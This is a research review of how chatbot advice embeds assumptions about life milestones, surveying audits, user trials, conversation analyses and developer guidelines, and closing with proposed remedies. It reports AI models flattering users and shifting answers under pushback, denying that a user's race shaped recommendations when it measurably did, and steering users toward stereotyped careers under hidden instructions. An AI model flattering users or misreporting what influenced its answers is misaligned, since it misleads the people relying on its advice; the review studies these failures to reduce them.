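Only one of these audits used direct questions about large personal decisions. Cahyono and Subramanian (2025) wrote 100 such questions for *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?*, 20 each on having children, quitting a job, ending a relationship, relocating and making a risky investment. In one, a user who believes that a child would bring "immense joy" asks whether to start trying now. Five models from 2024 and 2025 gave open-ended answers, and GPT-4o judged whether each was "safe".

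The models did very well by this measure, scoring 90% to 100% overall. On having children, four of the five scored 100% and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 95%. But the judge followed a counselling framework that rewards questions and neutral perspectives and penalises telling people what to do. Claude lost marks partly for advising users to leave clearly abusive partners and for opposing plainly unsound investments. The scores therefore measure how directive the models were, and good advice can lower them.

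The number of questions they asked is easier to interpret:

| Model | Answers with no question | Answers with six or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42% | 10% |
| GPT-4o mini | 38% | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 31% | 17% |
| o4-mini | 9% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 5% | 61% |

A model that asks the user no questions has to guess or hedge. GPT-4o did one or the other in more than 40% of its answers, although its "safety" score was 99.7%, so an answer can avoid giving orders without being based on any knowledge of the person. Questions can also contain assumptions. "How does your partner feel about having children?" assumes that the user has a partner. DeepSeek-Chat sensibly asked more questions in scenarios that the researchers had ranked as less clear-cut.

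In a separate experiment, the models chose an answer on a scale from "yes" to "no", with "need more information" in the middle, and the user then pushed back. When the user wanted to go ahead and asked the model to agree, most models moved towards yes. When the user didn't want to go ahead, almost all moved towards no, in some cases more than 70% of the time. This sycophancy makes the models poor advisers. It also suggests that their defaults about large decisions are weak once users state a wish. Defaults would then most affect users who have no settled wish or haven't said what it is. Cahyono and Subramanian's scores measure caution and pressure, so they don't show whether models lean towards having children when a user is undecided.

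### No audit of milestones

None of these studies measures what models assume about life milestones, such as whether a model expects a 40-year-old to have children, treats being single as temporary, treats childlessness as a decision still to be made, or discourages a career change at 50. These are the assumptions that a life script would most obviously include, and the evidence for them is indirect.

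The nearest thing to such an audit is *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026), which collected about 650,000 short stories written by 23 recent models in ten languages. Each prompt gave a situation, such as a job interview, and one fact about the main character, such as their age, religion or income. The model made up the rest, including marital status. Other models then extracted each character's profile across 19 attributes, and the researchers found more than 1,500 pairs of traits that occurred together unusually often. Older characters tended to be retired, manual workers tended to be men, and in all 23 models non-binary characters tended to work in the arts.

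The method can't detect a default that applies to everyone, however. To count as an association, a trait had to be at least twice as common among characters with the fixed attribute as among characters in general:

lift = share with the trait in the group / share with the trait among all characters

If 90% of characters of every age were married, the lift would be 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, and marriage would not show up. A trait that more than half of all characters have can never reach a lift of 2, because its rate in any group cannot exceed 100%. The threshold is reasonable for finding stereotypes about particular groups, which was the aim, but it excludes traits that a model gives to most people.

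Le Jeune and colleagues have published the stories and the profiles, so others could count how many of the 40-year-old characters are married and compare the figures with real populations. They also asked 247 people in Britain, and the models, how harmful each association was. On average, the models rated stereotypes about age and marital status as less harmful than the people did, and stereotypes about gender as more harmful. Developers who use models to check other models might therefore be more likely to miss assumptions about age and marriage than assumptions about gender.

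Models may make different assumptions about users than about characters in stories, and a direct audit would take little work. Researchers could send a model the question about the promotion 50 times, giving only the age and the job offer, and record whether each reply assumes a partner, asks about one or allows for either. If 70% of people that age had a partner and the model assumed one at the same rate, the chance that all 50 replies would assume one is about two in a hundred million. About 150 replies would be enough to tell a rate of 80% from one of 70%.

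Assumptions about some milestones would be harder to check than others. Census figures show how many 34-year-olds are married, so researchers can say how often "your spouse" is wrong. "When you meet the right person" is a prediction, so checking it would require knowing how many single people of that age later find a partner and how many want one.

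## What people do with the advice: trials and records of use

Researchers have only recently begun to study what, if anything, real users do after reading a chatbot's answer. The audits could not show this because their users were invented. Some researchers have run randomised trials, which assign people by chance to use a chatbot or not, or to use it under different conditions. Others have searched real conversations for signs that people let the chatbot make decisions for them.

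### How many people follow the advice

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, recruited 2,302 adults who broadly matched the UK population. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Each participant picked health, careers or relationships and answered some questions about it. Most then discussed a problem in that area for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT at the time. The researchers randomly assigned about one in nine participants to a control group, which talked to the same model about a hobby instead. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of the participants came back and reported whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

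Among people who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group. The chatbot gave the hobby group advice too, such as games to try, so their figure is a rough measure of how readily people say they have followed any chatbot suggestion. Discussing a personal problem raised the share by about 16 percentage points, with a plausible range of 10 to 22.

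All these figures are self-reported, so participants may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. They may also have counted doing a small part of the advice as following it. For example, if a chatbot told someone to update a CV, call a former colleague and think about another city, they might say they followed the advice after only updating the CV.

People who discussed careers followed the advice less often (64.8%) than people who discussed relationships (70.5%) or health (73.0%). Only the gap between careers and health was statistically significant, and all three rates are below the overall 75.6%, so they must come from a differently defined group. Luettgau and colleagues also had a language model rate how consequential, reversible and time-consuming each conversation's main piece of advice was, and found no clear relationship between these ratings and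 whether people followed the advice. Even high-stakes advice had a follow rate above 60%. But most participants brought fairly minor problems, and the researchers did not vary the stakes experimentally, so the trial offers little evidence about people deciding whether to emigrate or have a child.

Participants were slightly more likely to follow the advice when the model had their personal details (77.7% against 73.6%). Personalisation was assigned at random, so the details probably caused the difference. The audits suggest that such details can replace a bad guess or prompt a new one, and either way the user becomes a little more likely to follow the advice. Participants also followed advice more often if they had rated it surprising. This is only a correlation, but it is some evidence that they weren't just agreeing to things they already meant to do.

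Following the advice brought no lasting gain in well-being over a casual chat. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed a hobby, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice did feel better than people who ignored it, but the same was true of advice about hobbies. This may be because people who are ready to change something tend both to follow advice and to feel better, whatever the advice is.

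The trial supports the claim that many users follow a chatbot's advice, at least in small matters. It had no comparison group that asked a friend or nobody, so it can't show whether a chatbot has more influence than other advisers. The researchers also didn't look for life-path assumptions in the advice or ask what participants had considered doing.

### Stereotypes that pass from a model to an essay

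To test whether a model passes an assumption on to a person, researchers need to control the model's assumptions. Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026), in *Contaminated Collaboration*, asked 123 undergraduates to read a short biography of a fictional student and write that student a career plan of at least 200 words that named a career and justified it. Each biography had a male and a female version that differed only in the name and pronouns.

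Hossain and colleagues randomly assigned the undergraduates to one of three groups. One group wrote without AI. Another used Llama 3.3 70B with instructions to suggest careers based on experience and skills. The third used the same model with hidden instructions to steer men towards typically male jobs and women towards typically female ones. Students in both AI groups had to send the model at least three messages. The researchers counted a career as stereotypical if more than 60% of American workers in it were of the fictional student's gender. They had also asked each version of the model to write essays on its own.

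| Group | Undergraduates | Their essays with a stereotypical career | The model's own essays with a stereotypical career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased model | 42 | 71% | 74% |
| No AI | 40 | 45% | – |
| Neutral model | 41 | 39% | 35% |

Undergraduates who used a model recommended stereotypical careers about as often as that model did on its own, but they did not simply copy it. The biased model alone chose a mostly female occupation for women 93.5% of the time. Undergraduates did so in 70% of their essays about women when they used the biased model and in 15% when they used the neutral one. The model's bias made much less difference in essays about men, which recommended a mostly male occupation 74% of the time with the biased model and 62% with the neutral one.

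The groups were small, so the 26-point gap between the biased model and no AI could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 47 points. The difference between the neutral model and no AI could easily be due to chance, so the experiment is not evidence that a fair chatbot makes people less prone to stereotypes. The neutral model also had a default, since essays written with it recommended mostly male occupations for 62% of the men and 60% of the women. That treats both alike, but a woman or man who would enjoy teaching small children might still not get the suggestion.

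None of the 42 undergraduates who used the biased model reported noticing anything unusual. On average, they rated its influence on their recommendation 3.5 out of 5, slightly lower than the neutral group did. So they knew the model had influenced them but not in which direction, and they had no way to find out, because each saw only one version of one biography. Users who get stereotyped advice from a chatbot are in the same position.

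The undergraduates were choosing for someone else, and had read only a few lines about that person. People choosing for themselves know far more about their own talents and dislikes and have to live with the choice, so a stereotyped suggestion should influence them less. The bias was also much cruder than anything in the audits, because the researchers had told the model to stereotype. The result applies more directly to people who advise others based on little information, such as a school counsellor who drafts recommendations with a chatbot.

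Hossain and colleagues also describe an experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026), which gave people a writing assistant whose suggested completions favoured one side of an issue. Users' attitudes moved towards that side, and they often did not recognise the influence. This is closer to a change in how people see their own lives, but a person's view of a public issue may rest on a few news stories, whereas their view of marriage rests on years of watching relatives. The participants were also putting the assistant's view into their own text, as a user does when a chatbot drafts their personal statement for a nursing course, but not when they skim a list of things to consider.

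Other writing experiments suggest that writing tools reinforce stereotypes more easily than they counter them. According to Hossain and colleagues, Baumler and Daumé found in 2026 that people still wrote stereotypical stories when a predictive-text tool suggested words that went against the stereotype. In an earlier German study, an assistant with no measurable bias left no bias in students' writing. If the same held for life advice, mentioning an unusual path once would widen a user's ideas less than mentioning a usual path once would confirm them.

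### Whether advice makes people more alike

If chatbots lead their users towards the same few paths, people who consult them should make more similar choices than people who don't. Sycophancy should have the opposite effect, since a chatbot that agrees with everyone would push people further in the directions they already favoured. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested which happens, with 1,510 Americans and 30 decision problems from economics. Each participant faced ten of the problems, and each problem had four steps:

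1. The participant read the problem, for example how much of $3 to send to a stranger, and said which way they were leaning.
2. Chance decided whether they talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to one with instructions to be more supportive of their leaning, or talked to none. The conversations lasted from two and a half to four minutes.
3. The participant made the final decision.
4. The researchers compared the average decisions of people who had started out leaning in opposite directions.

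Without a chatbot, the two sides ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart. With the ordinary chatbot, the gap was 0.22 standard deviations smaller, or about a fifth, even though the chatbot was sycophantic and gave 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that such a chatbot would push people apart. With the more sycophantic version, the gap was about the same as without any chatbot.

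Conlon and Schwardmann think participants mainly learned something. In one problem, participants estimated a person's tax bill from simplified tax tables. Someone who starts too high and someone who starts too low will move closer together if both get nearer to the correct figure. On problems with a correct answer, the errors of people who had talked to the chatbot were 0.12 standard deviations smaller. The two sides also moved closer together in conversations where the chatbot stated more facts. Even a slanted adviser can be informative, because users who expect flattery can discount it and use the rest.

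People's choices can therefore become more alike without their options narrowing. Suppose two people get the promotion offer in another city. One leans towards going and hasn't thought about what the move would cost, and the other leans towards staying and hasn't thought of asking for a three-month trial. If a chatbot raises both points, both may end up asking for a trial, and each will have considered more than before. Now suppose that one of them leans towards asking to work remotely, and the chatbot talks only about schools and house prices. If that person drops the idea and moves too, their choices are again more alike, but an option has disappeared. Because the gap between their choices shrinks in both cases, researchers would have to know what people had considered to tell the cases apart.

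Learning is a less certain explanation for the problems without a correct answer, such as how much to give away. People on the two sides converged about as much on these problems as on the others. The evidence for learning is that participants felt surer they had made the best decision for themselves, but they would also feel surer if the chatbot had made one choice seem normal. Their guesses about what other participants had chosen also converged, by 0.11 standard deviations. So a few minutes with a chatbot can change people's beliefs about what others do, which affects whether they regard a choice as acceptable. If chatbots describe other people's lives inaccurately, many users may come to share the same mistaken beliefs.

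Participants split small sums, priced two bags of coffee or forecast a company's earnings, and none of the 30 problems was a life choice. The screen showed every possible answer, so participants could see options the chatbot didn't mention. The chatbot also rarely had to guess anything about the participant, because the suggested opening message described the problem and the participant's leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann warn that flattery might have stronger effects on decisions closer to a person's identity. In such decisions, a chatbot that encouraged every leaning would preserve the variety among users, including in their mistakes.

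People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than people who used it less. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that regular users have learned to see through the flattery. In the British trial, experienced chatbot users were also more likely to follow the advice. This also fits the simpler explanation that people who use chatbots a lot trust them more.

### When an AI agent makes the choice

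Some AI systems, called *agents*, act for people as well as advising them. An agent may book the restaurant or buy the book itself, and the user may never see the alternatives. *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) compared agents' choices with people's own. Each of 348 participants picked 10 to 15 films from a catalogue of 150, and did the same with books and podcasts. Two agents then picked the same number of items for each participant. The *generic* agent had no information about the person, and the *personalised* one had a 20-line summary that a model had written from the person's past messages to ChatGPT.

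The generic agent picked far more popular titles than people picked for themselves (d = −2.20 for how unusual the titles were). This very large difference is partly a result of the design, since the agent had the same catalogue and much the same instruction for everybody. Its picks for any one person were more varied than the person's own and better spread across categories such as comedy and documentary. The personalised agent chose more unusual titles than people did for themselves (d = 0.74), but its choices would appeal to a slightly narrower range of personalities (d = −0.18).

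In a separate study with data from 1,000 Facebook users, GPT-4o repeatedly chose between two pages that a user followed. The generic and personalised agents both favoured the more popular page, although the differences were much smaller (d = 0.21 and 0.08). Both also chose from a narrower range of topics than random picks would have, and the personalised agent's range was the narrower of the two. Personalisation therefore protected people somewhat from becoming like everyone else, but kept them closer to what they already liked. Similarly, an agent that searched for jobs using someone's employment record might find posts that suited them well but never look outside their field.

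The same experiment also produced a more reassuring result about advice. When participants chose for themselves, the site randomly assigned them to see its film catalogue in random order, in an order ChatGPT had chosen for a general audience, or in an order ChatGPT had chosen for them. The order made almost no difference to how unusual or varied their choices were, though it mattered much more in the light-bulb experiments. The film result suggests that people can resist a ranking when they can easily see everything on it and already know their own taste. A ranking of employment terms may have more influence, since few people know what they want from a severance package as clearly as they know whether they like horror films.

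### Handing decisions over

Some users treat a chatbot as if it were an agent, by asking it to decide and then doing as it suggests. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They were interested in *disempowerment*, by which they mean that a person's beliefs become inaccurate, or that the person's value judgements or actions stop reflecting what they really value. A transcript seldom reveals what someone really values, so they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. Two of their three categories concern people who hand something over, and they graded each on four levels:

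| Level | Handing over value judgements | Handing over decisions and actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | The chatbot helps users work out their own values | Users stay in control, or want help only with technical or minor tasks |
| Mild | Users sometimes ask for its opinion but keep their authority | Users want input, mostly on minor decisions |
| Moderate | Users regularly treat it as the judge of right and wrong, for example by asking if they are a good person | Users regularly hand over some significant decisions and keep asking what to do |
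| Severe | Users rely on it systematically for moral judgement | Users hand over many decisions in different areas of life |

The remaining category covers distorted beliefs, for example when a chatbot confirms a user's delusion that the government is following them.

Language models did the grading because the researchers could not read so many private conversations. One version of Claude discarded conversations with no bearing on the question, such as technical ones, and a stronger version graded the rest. In a check against human graders, more than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of the human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a conversation that a person graded "mild" and the model graded "moderate" would count as agreement, even though only moderate and severe conversations enter the main comparisons. The first step also discarded about a tenth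 of the conversations it should have kept.

Severe cases were rare. The most common type, distorted beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, and each of the two types of handing over occurred in 0.01% to 0.1%. Moderate or severe cases of any type were much more common when people discussed their private lives, occurring in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but less than 1% of those about software. Software accounted for about 40% of all conversations, which kept the overall rate low.

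The 8% includes distorted beliefs, for example about what a partner is secretly thinking, so it doesn't measure how many people let Claude make their relationship decisions. The "moderate" level for decisions is also close to ordinary advice-seeking, since people who want advice tend to ask what they should do. Sharma and colleagues stress that deferring to someone isn't harmful in itself, citing patients and doctors as an example.

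Their summaries of the conversations show that users most often delegated decisions and actions about personal relationships, followed by careers. Many users asked for the exact wording of a message to someone they were dating and apparently sent it unchanged. In conversations about value judgements, Claude labelled partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing one side, and sometimes recommended ending the relationship. Users rarely objected. Advice to leave a partner is closer to the preference for growth over connection that Chen and colleagues found than to the conventional life script, in which people marry and stay married.

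About 0.018% of the conversations, roughly 270, showed signs that a user had acted against their own values. Typically the user had sent a message Claude had drafted and then regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues found no such signs for value judgements. They consider their figures a minimum, since people who regret something may never tell the chatbot.

Counting regrets also misses people whose wishes have shrunk to fit the advice, like those of Elster's fox, and people to whom the alternative never occurred. Users' approval doesn't help either, because in a separate set of rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. Records like these can show that people hand over decisions, and roughly how often, but not which options they would otherwise have considered.

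Some people openly want a chatbot to choose for them. In *Letters from Future Self* (2025), young adults explored careers by exchanging messages with a chatbot that played their older selves, established in a profession. Some asked it to predict how their careers would turn out, and one participant wished that the future self "would just tell me the answer". The design assumes a life path for the user, since the future self has already taken one. Participants who knew nobody who could give career advice valued these conversations most, and they presumably had the fewest other futures to compare with this one.

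### Options and ambitions before and after

Very few researchers have asked people which futures they see as open to them both before and after giving them a chatbot's advice. The closest study is a trial by Soh and colleagues. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) later analysed its conversations. Over four days, young adults chose a career goal, picked an obstacle and a strategy for overcoming it, planned three steps, and imagined their future selves. The trial randomly assigned them to do this in conversation with GPT-4o or by answering nearly the same questions in an online form. They completed questionnaires about their career identity before the programme, just after it and a month later.

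The trial ran first with 165 students and then with a national sample, of whom 224 finished. In the national sample, people who talked to GPT-4o ended up less committed to their career plans, and had more doubts about them, than people who filled in the form. They were also more flexible about their careers, and a month later they were exploring a broader range of careers. These differences were all small, from 0.04 to 0.13 in standardised units, and the differences between the two formats were not statistically significant among the students.

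Four days of conversation left people somewhat more open and less settled, the opposite of what we would expect if chatbots narrowed people's sense of what is possible. This was a disappointing result for a programme meant to help people commit to a career. A wider search is good for people's sense of what is possible, but more doubt may not be if it makes them think less of their chances.

However, the trial is a weak test of ordinary chatbot advice. In the national sample, GPT-4o was told to ask questions and keep its replies to one or two sentences, and its instructions did not ask for advice. It therefore had little room to bring in a spouse or a house, whereas a chatbot answering the question about the promotion writes several paragraphs of suggestions. The comparison group also filled in a form that asked the same thoughtful questions, and people who did neither might have explored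 less than either group.

Nepal and colleagues coded all 17,930 messages in the conversations to find out why people had become less settled. Their best explanation is that GPT-4o kept pressing for a decision. In one exchange, it asked a participant whether seeking advice or applying widely would be the better way to find a better-paid job. The participant preferred to do both. GPT-4o agreed that this was possible but again asked which to start with, and the participant hesitantly chose to seek advice. The participants GPT-4o pressed most often were the most doubtful at the end.

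The doubt may have come first, since hesitant answers are more likely to prompt GPT-4o to ask again. Nepal and colleagues adjusted for how doubtful people were at the start, but only 107 participants had complete data, and the study did not randomise how often GPT-4o pressed them. Still, the exchange shows how a chatbot can narrow a choice without recommending anything. It offered two options, and when the participant found a third, it led them back to the first two.

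GPT-4o praised participants in about half of its messages and challenged them in only 1.2%, although it was instructed not to be too agreeable and to challenge them gently. The amount of praise had no detectable connection with how people's career plans developed. Users with conventional and unconventional plans alike would have got plenty of approval and almost no questions about whether there might be another way to live.

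The closing survey asked participants to list the career options they still considered open, which directly measures their consideration set. Other studies have used less direct measures. In *Same Stories, Different Journeys* (2026), 24 job seekers spent half an hour exploring careers, either by browsing posts on the social network RedNote or by using a chat system built on such posts. Before and after, they answered 34 questions about how difficult they found career decisions. With so few people, the comparison could reliably detect only very large effects. The answers also can't show whether someone finds the decision easier because they understand their options better or because they have fewer.

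In March 2026, researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology in Shenzhen registered a trial on how AI affects people's career preferences, *Experimental Study on the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. A change in preferences would bear more directly on the concern about narrowing than anything in the British trial or the essay experiment. But a student's favourite career can stay the same even if they stop considering all the others after talking to a chatbot.

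## Ways to make advice less narrowing

Chatbot companies can change how their products give advice without waiting for a trial that measures people's *sense of the possible*. They have already published principles that bear on assumptions about life paths, but only in general terms.

### What developers say they want

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated its *Model Spec*, a public document about how its models should behave. The company explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values to judge situations their instructions don't cover. Two of the new version's five core values matter most here. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises faithfulness to human intent as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them", and human agency as strengthening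 people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that fits the invented answer about the promotion well. In it, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out overlooked consequences and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its forecast of the user's choice "as a decision the user has already made". The phrase "before the kids arrive" treats having children as already decided. OpenAI's example is a user who might regret sending an angry email, so applying the passage to a passing remark about children is an interpretation.

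The Spec's new guidance on context is more specific. According to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026), a model should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and when something is unclear or sensitive, it should state its assumption or ask. Cornelißen's examples are an agent that checks with the user before paying a bill with changed bank details, and a draft email to colleagues that must not reveal a pregnancy. Developers would still have to decide whether a guess that the user has a spouse counts as "unclear". The update also tells models to follow relevant social norms by default. OpenAI presumably means norms of conduct, but a life script is also a set of social norms, and a model that followed the script would be more likely to mention the spouse.

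OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company has also asked the public where they disagree with the balance it strikes.

Anthropic has a comparable document for Claude, which it calls a constitution. By Anthropic's account, it requires guidance to be honest and to preserve users' autonomy, and the company has begun to monitor whether Claude complies. According to the version published in January 2026, Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. An assumption about marriage, repeated in thousands of conversations, could have a similar effect even though Claude isn't quite promoting a view.

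### Asking, and stating the assumption

A chatbot can ask about the user's circumstances before it gives advice. In the school counselling audit, facts about a student reduced the differences between groups, and a user's answers should replace guesses in the same way. Conditional wording, such as "if you have a partner", takes less effort but soon becomes unwieldy, because each yes-or-no fact the chatbot doesn't know doubles the number of situations its answer has to cover. Four unknowns (whether the user has a partner, children, savings or a relative who needs care) produce 16 situations, so asking is quicker.

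Nobody wants to fill in a questionnaire before getting advice, so the chatbot has to choose its questions. A rough measure of what an assumption costs if the chatbot leaves it unstated is:

expected harm = chance that it is wrong × chance that the user doesn't notice × harm if both happen

Suppose a chatbot's mention of "your spouse" is wrong for 30% of users, and 95% of those users notice at once. The phrase then misleads 1.5% of all users. If "before the kids arrive" is also wrong for 30%, but only half of them notice, it misleads 15%. These figures are hypothetical, but they suggest that a chatbot that can ask only one question should ask about children, even though wrongly assuming a spouse seems like the worse mistake.

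When a chatbot states an assumption, such as "I'm assuming you'd like children," the user is more likely to notice it and can correct it with a single word. There is reason to expect this to help, because people in the experiments on restrictive policies tended to object only when something drew their attention to the restriction. But the simulated conversations about stereotypical topics suggest that a correction may not last. A stated assumption can also sound like a norm. "I'm assuming you'd like children" implies that most people would, more than "Are children part of your plans?" does.

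### Adding options and leaving the choice open

Mentioning options outside the life script should help people who hadn't thought of them. The closest evidence comes from Nedungadi's experiments on recalling brands. But a single mention probably has only a small effect, judging by the scientists' visits in Paris and the writing tool that countered stereotypes.

*Active choice* means that people must pick an option, with none selected in advance. A World Bank blog post describes an experiment in which 55 employees of an educational institution imagined that their employer recommended a flu shot, which might also cut their insurance costs. When they could tick a box to get the shot, 42% did. When they had to tick either "I will" or "I will not", 62% chose the shot. When the refusal option also included a warning that refusing could mean a higher risk of flu and no savings, 75% chose the shot.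 The groups averaged fewer than 20 people, so the gap between the first two results could easily be chance.

The same post reports a much larger field test, in which 9,950 pharmacy customers got a recorded phone call about automatic prescription refills. When the message asked whether they were interested, 15% signed up, compared with 32% when they had to choose between refilling prescriptions "by themselves each time" and having it done for them. The second message made one option sound like a chore, and the test had no neutrally worded version, so it doesn't show how much active choice alone raised sign-ups. The organ donation experiment is better evidence of that effect, because the people without a default chose between neutrally worded options, and they agreed to donate far more often than those who started as non-donors.

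A chatbot can describe the options in neutral words and then ask which one appeals. It should also let the user put off the decision or name another option, so that it doesn't press people as GPT-4o did in the career trial.

### Telling users what shaped the answer

OpenAI also wants its models to answer questions about their use of context fully and correctly. Cornelißen reports a related aim in the Spec, that users should never have to wonder whether personalisation made their answer worse. Models from 2024 fell far short of the first aim. Kantharuban and colleagues asked models to recommend universities and neighbourhoods, then asked, "Did my race influence your recommendations?" When non-white users had stated their race, the models usually said yes. When the users had only hinted at it, the models said yes at most 7.7% of the time.

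Some of those denials may have been true, since a hint didn't always change the list. But on average, the lists still differed from those for users who gave no hint of race. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet denied using race, the neighbourhoods it had recommended to Black users were 17.1% Black on average, compared with 12.5% when the user gave no hint.

A model's explanation of its own answer is just more generated text, so better disclosure probably needs a different method. A developer could run a paired audit for a single user by asking the question several times with the cue and several times without it, then showing the user what changed. This would take several times as much computation per answer, so it makes more sense for a question about where to study than for one about dinner.

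Ignoring identity would not make the advice neutral. In the same study, users who revealed nothing about themselves got recommendations much like those for white users, so users from other groups had to reveal more to get suggestions that suited them equally well. A chatbot that states what influenced its list may also miss differences in how it describes the options. Dialect alone barely changed which universities the models suggested, but it changed the reasons they gave. When students had the same concerns about cost, the models stressed lenient admissions more in response to a dialect associated with Hispanic speakers, and part-time work more in response to one associated with Black speakers.

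### Tuning advice to a person's values

A chatbot could start from the user's own priorities instead of guessing from the user's group. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, used a 57-item questionnaire that measures how much a person prioritises each of 19 values, such as security or achievement. They chose 152 contrasting profiles from a survey of 959 Americans and had a language model write 1,501 dilemmas in which two values conflict. In a sample of real chatbot conversations, a quarter of the requests for personal advice contained such a conflict.

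Most people hold values that have nothing to do with a given question, so the method first selects the relevant ones:

1. A language model rates how relevant each value is to the dilemma, as 0, 0.5 or 1.
2. The program multiplies this rating by the value's importance to the person, which is negative for anything the person cares about less than their own average.
3. The two values with the highest scores go into the chatbot's instructions, along with up to two relevant values to play down.

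Suppose the 34-year-old scores 1.2 for caring for people close to them, 0.4 for independence and −0.6 for achievement, and the model rates the relevance of these values to the promotion as 0.5, 1 and 1. Multiplying each score by its relevance gives 0.6, 0.4 and −0.6, so the advice would stress care and independence and play down achievement, although the question is about a career.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh then compared the ranking of values in each reply with the person's own ranking. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match. Language models scored both the match and the logic of the replies.

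| What the model had to go on | Match with the person's values | Logical quality (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 | 3.95 |
| All 19 values | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| The values selected for the question | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| The selected values, plus fine-tuning | 0.52 | 3.41 |

Giving the model four demographic facts at once did not help it match people's priorities, nor did it help a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. This weakens the argument that advice based on a user's group gives people what they want, at least for broad values and these models.

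Readers noticed much less difference than the scores suggest. When 51 people rated how strongly replies expressed the selected values, the average rose only from 4.44 to 4.62 on a six-point scale. That test used only the instructions, not the fine-tuning that produced the best match. The dilemmas were artificial, and nobody acted on the advice.

The models were worst at matching people who prioritise power, status, achievement or wealth. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the models' defaults are caring and cautious, which seems to contradict Chen and colleagues' finding that models put growth ahead of connection. Both could be right, because Chen's team scored forced choices, while Poole and Jahanbakhsh scored the values expressed in written replies. A reply can recommend taking a promotion even if most of its sentences are about other people's feelings.

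Value profiles are also sensitive. Advice that matches a person's values is likely to be more persuasive, so a company could use the same profile to sell them something. Poole and Jahanbakhsh call for informed consent that people can withdraw, and for telling users when a reply is tailored to their values.

### How Anthropic changed its advice on relationships

A company must be able to measure a fault before it can train it away, and Anthropic has measured flattery and trained against it. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships. Users pushed back more often in relationship conversations than in others (21% versus 15%), and Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when users pushed back (18% versus 9%). Anthropic therefore built its artificial training scenarios around the ways people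 push back, such as giving a lot of one-sided detail.

Researchers tested the newer models by having them continue real conversations in which older versions had flattered the user, as if the new model had written the earlier replies. In this deliberately difficult test, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationships, and it also improved on other topics. Anthropic doesn't claim that the new scenarios caused the drop, because many things change between models.

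A similar grader could look for life-path assumptions by marking every claim about the user that the user never made. It would easily catch "your spouse" but, like the audits, would have trouble detecting omissions. Training against flattery might also make a model keep a wrong assumption, because the model learns to hold its position when users object. The training would have to distinguish an objection to the advice from a correction such as "I'm not married".

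### The promotion again

Here is how a chatbot might answer the 34-year-old if it used most of these remedies. Like the original, the answer is invented.

> Congratulations on the offer. Whatever you decide, I'd suggest getting the salary and moving costs in writing. Three things would change my advice. Do you most want more money, responsibility, free time or something else? Would anyone have to move with you or manage without you? When does your employer need an answer? For now I'm assuming you could move if you wanted to. You could accept, ask to do the job remotely, ask for a trial period, or ask for a raise where you are. You could also say no because you like your life as it is. Which would you pick today, and what makes you hesitate?

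| Remedy | Words in the new answer | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Asking about circumstances | "Would anyone have to move with you" | No advice on partners or schools until the user replies |
| Asking about values | "What do you want more of" | Hard to answer for someone who came because they don't know |
| Stating the assumption | "I'm assuming that you could move" | A sentence that most users don't need |
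| Adding options | "ask to do the job remotely" | Some options may be impossible in this job |
| Active choice | "Which would you pick today" | May press someone who needs more time |

The new answer has 110 words, compared with 60 in the original, and one direct instruction instead of four. The original was better for a married user who plans to have children, at least until they reply. The new answer doesn't mention identity cues, because the user revealed only an age and the chatbot can't reliably tell whether the age influenced its reply.

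A simpler change would replace "your spouse" with "a partner, if you have one" and keep the rest of the original. This adds a few words and removes a false assumption about single users, but it doesn't give them more options to consider.

### Objections

The new answer still contains the assumptions that the employer will negotiate, that refusing won't cost the user their job, and that the user's own wishes should settle the matter. In a family that makes such decisions together, asking what the user wants may be the wrong place to start. Developers can't remove every assumption, so they have to decide which ones are harmful enough that the chatbot should ask about them.

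Conventional paths are also often worth recommending. Banks, schools and relatives know how to help people who follow them, and a user who asks how to buy a house doesn't want a paragraph on the merits of renting. According to the World Bank post, defaults work best when one course of action suits most people, and less well when different options suit different people. Starting a pension suits most employees, but people differ on whether having children by 35 suits them, so a chatbot has more reason to assume that a user will want a pension.

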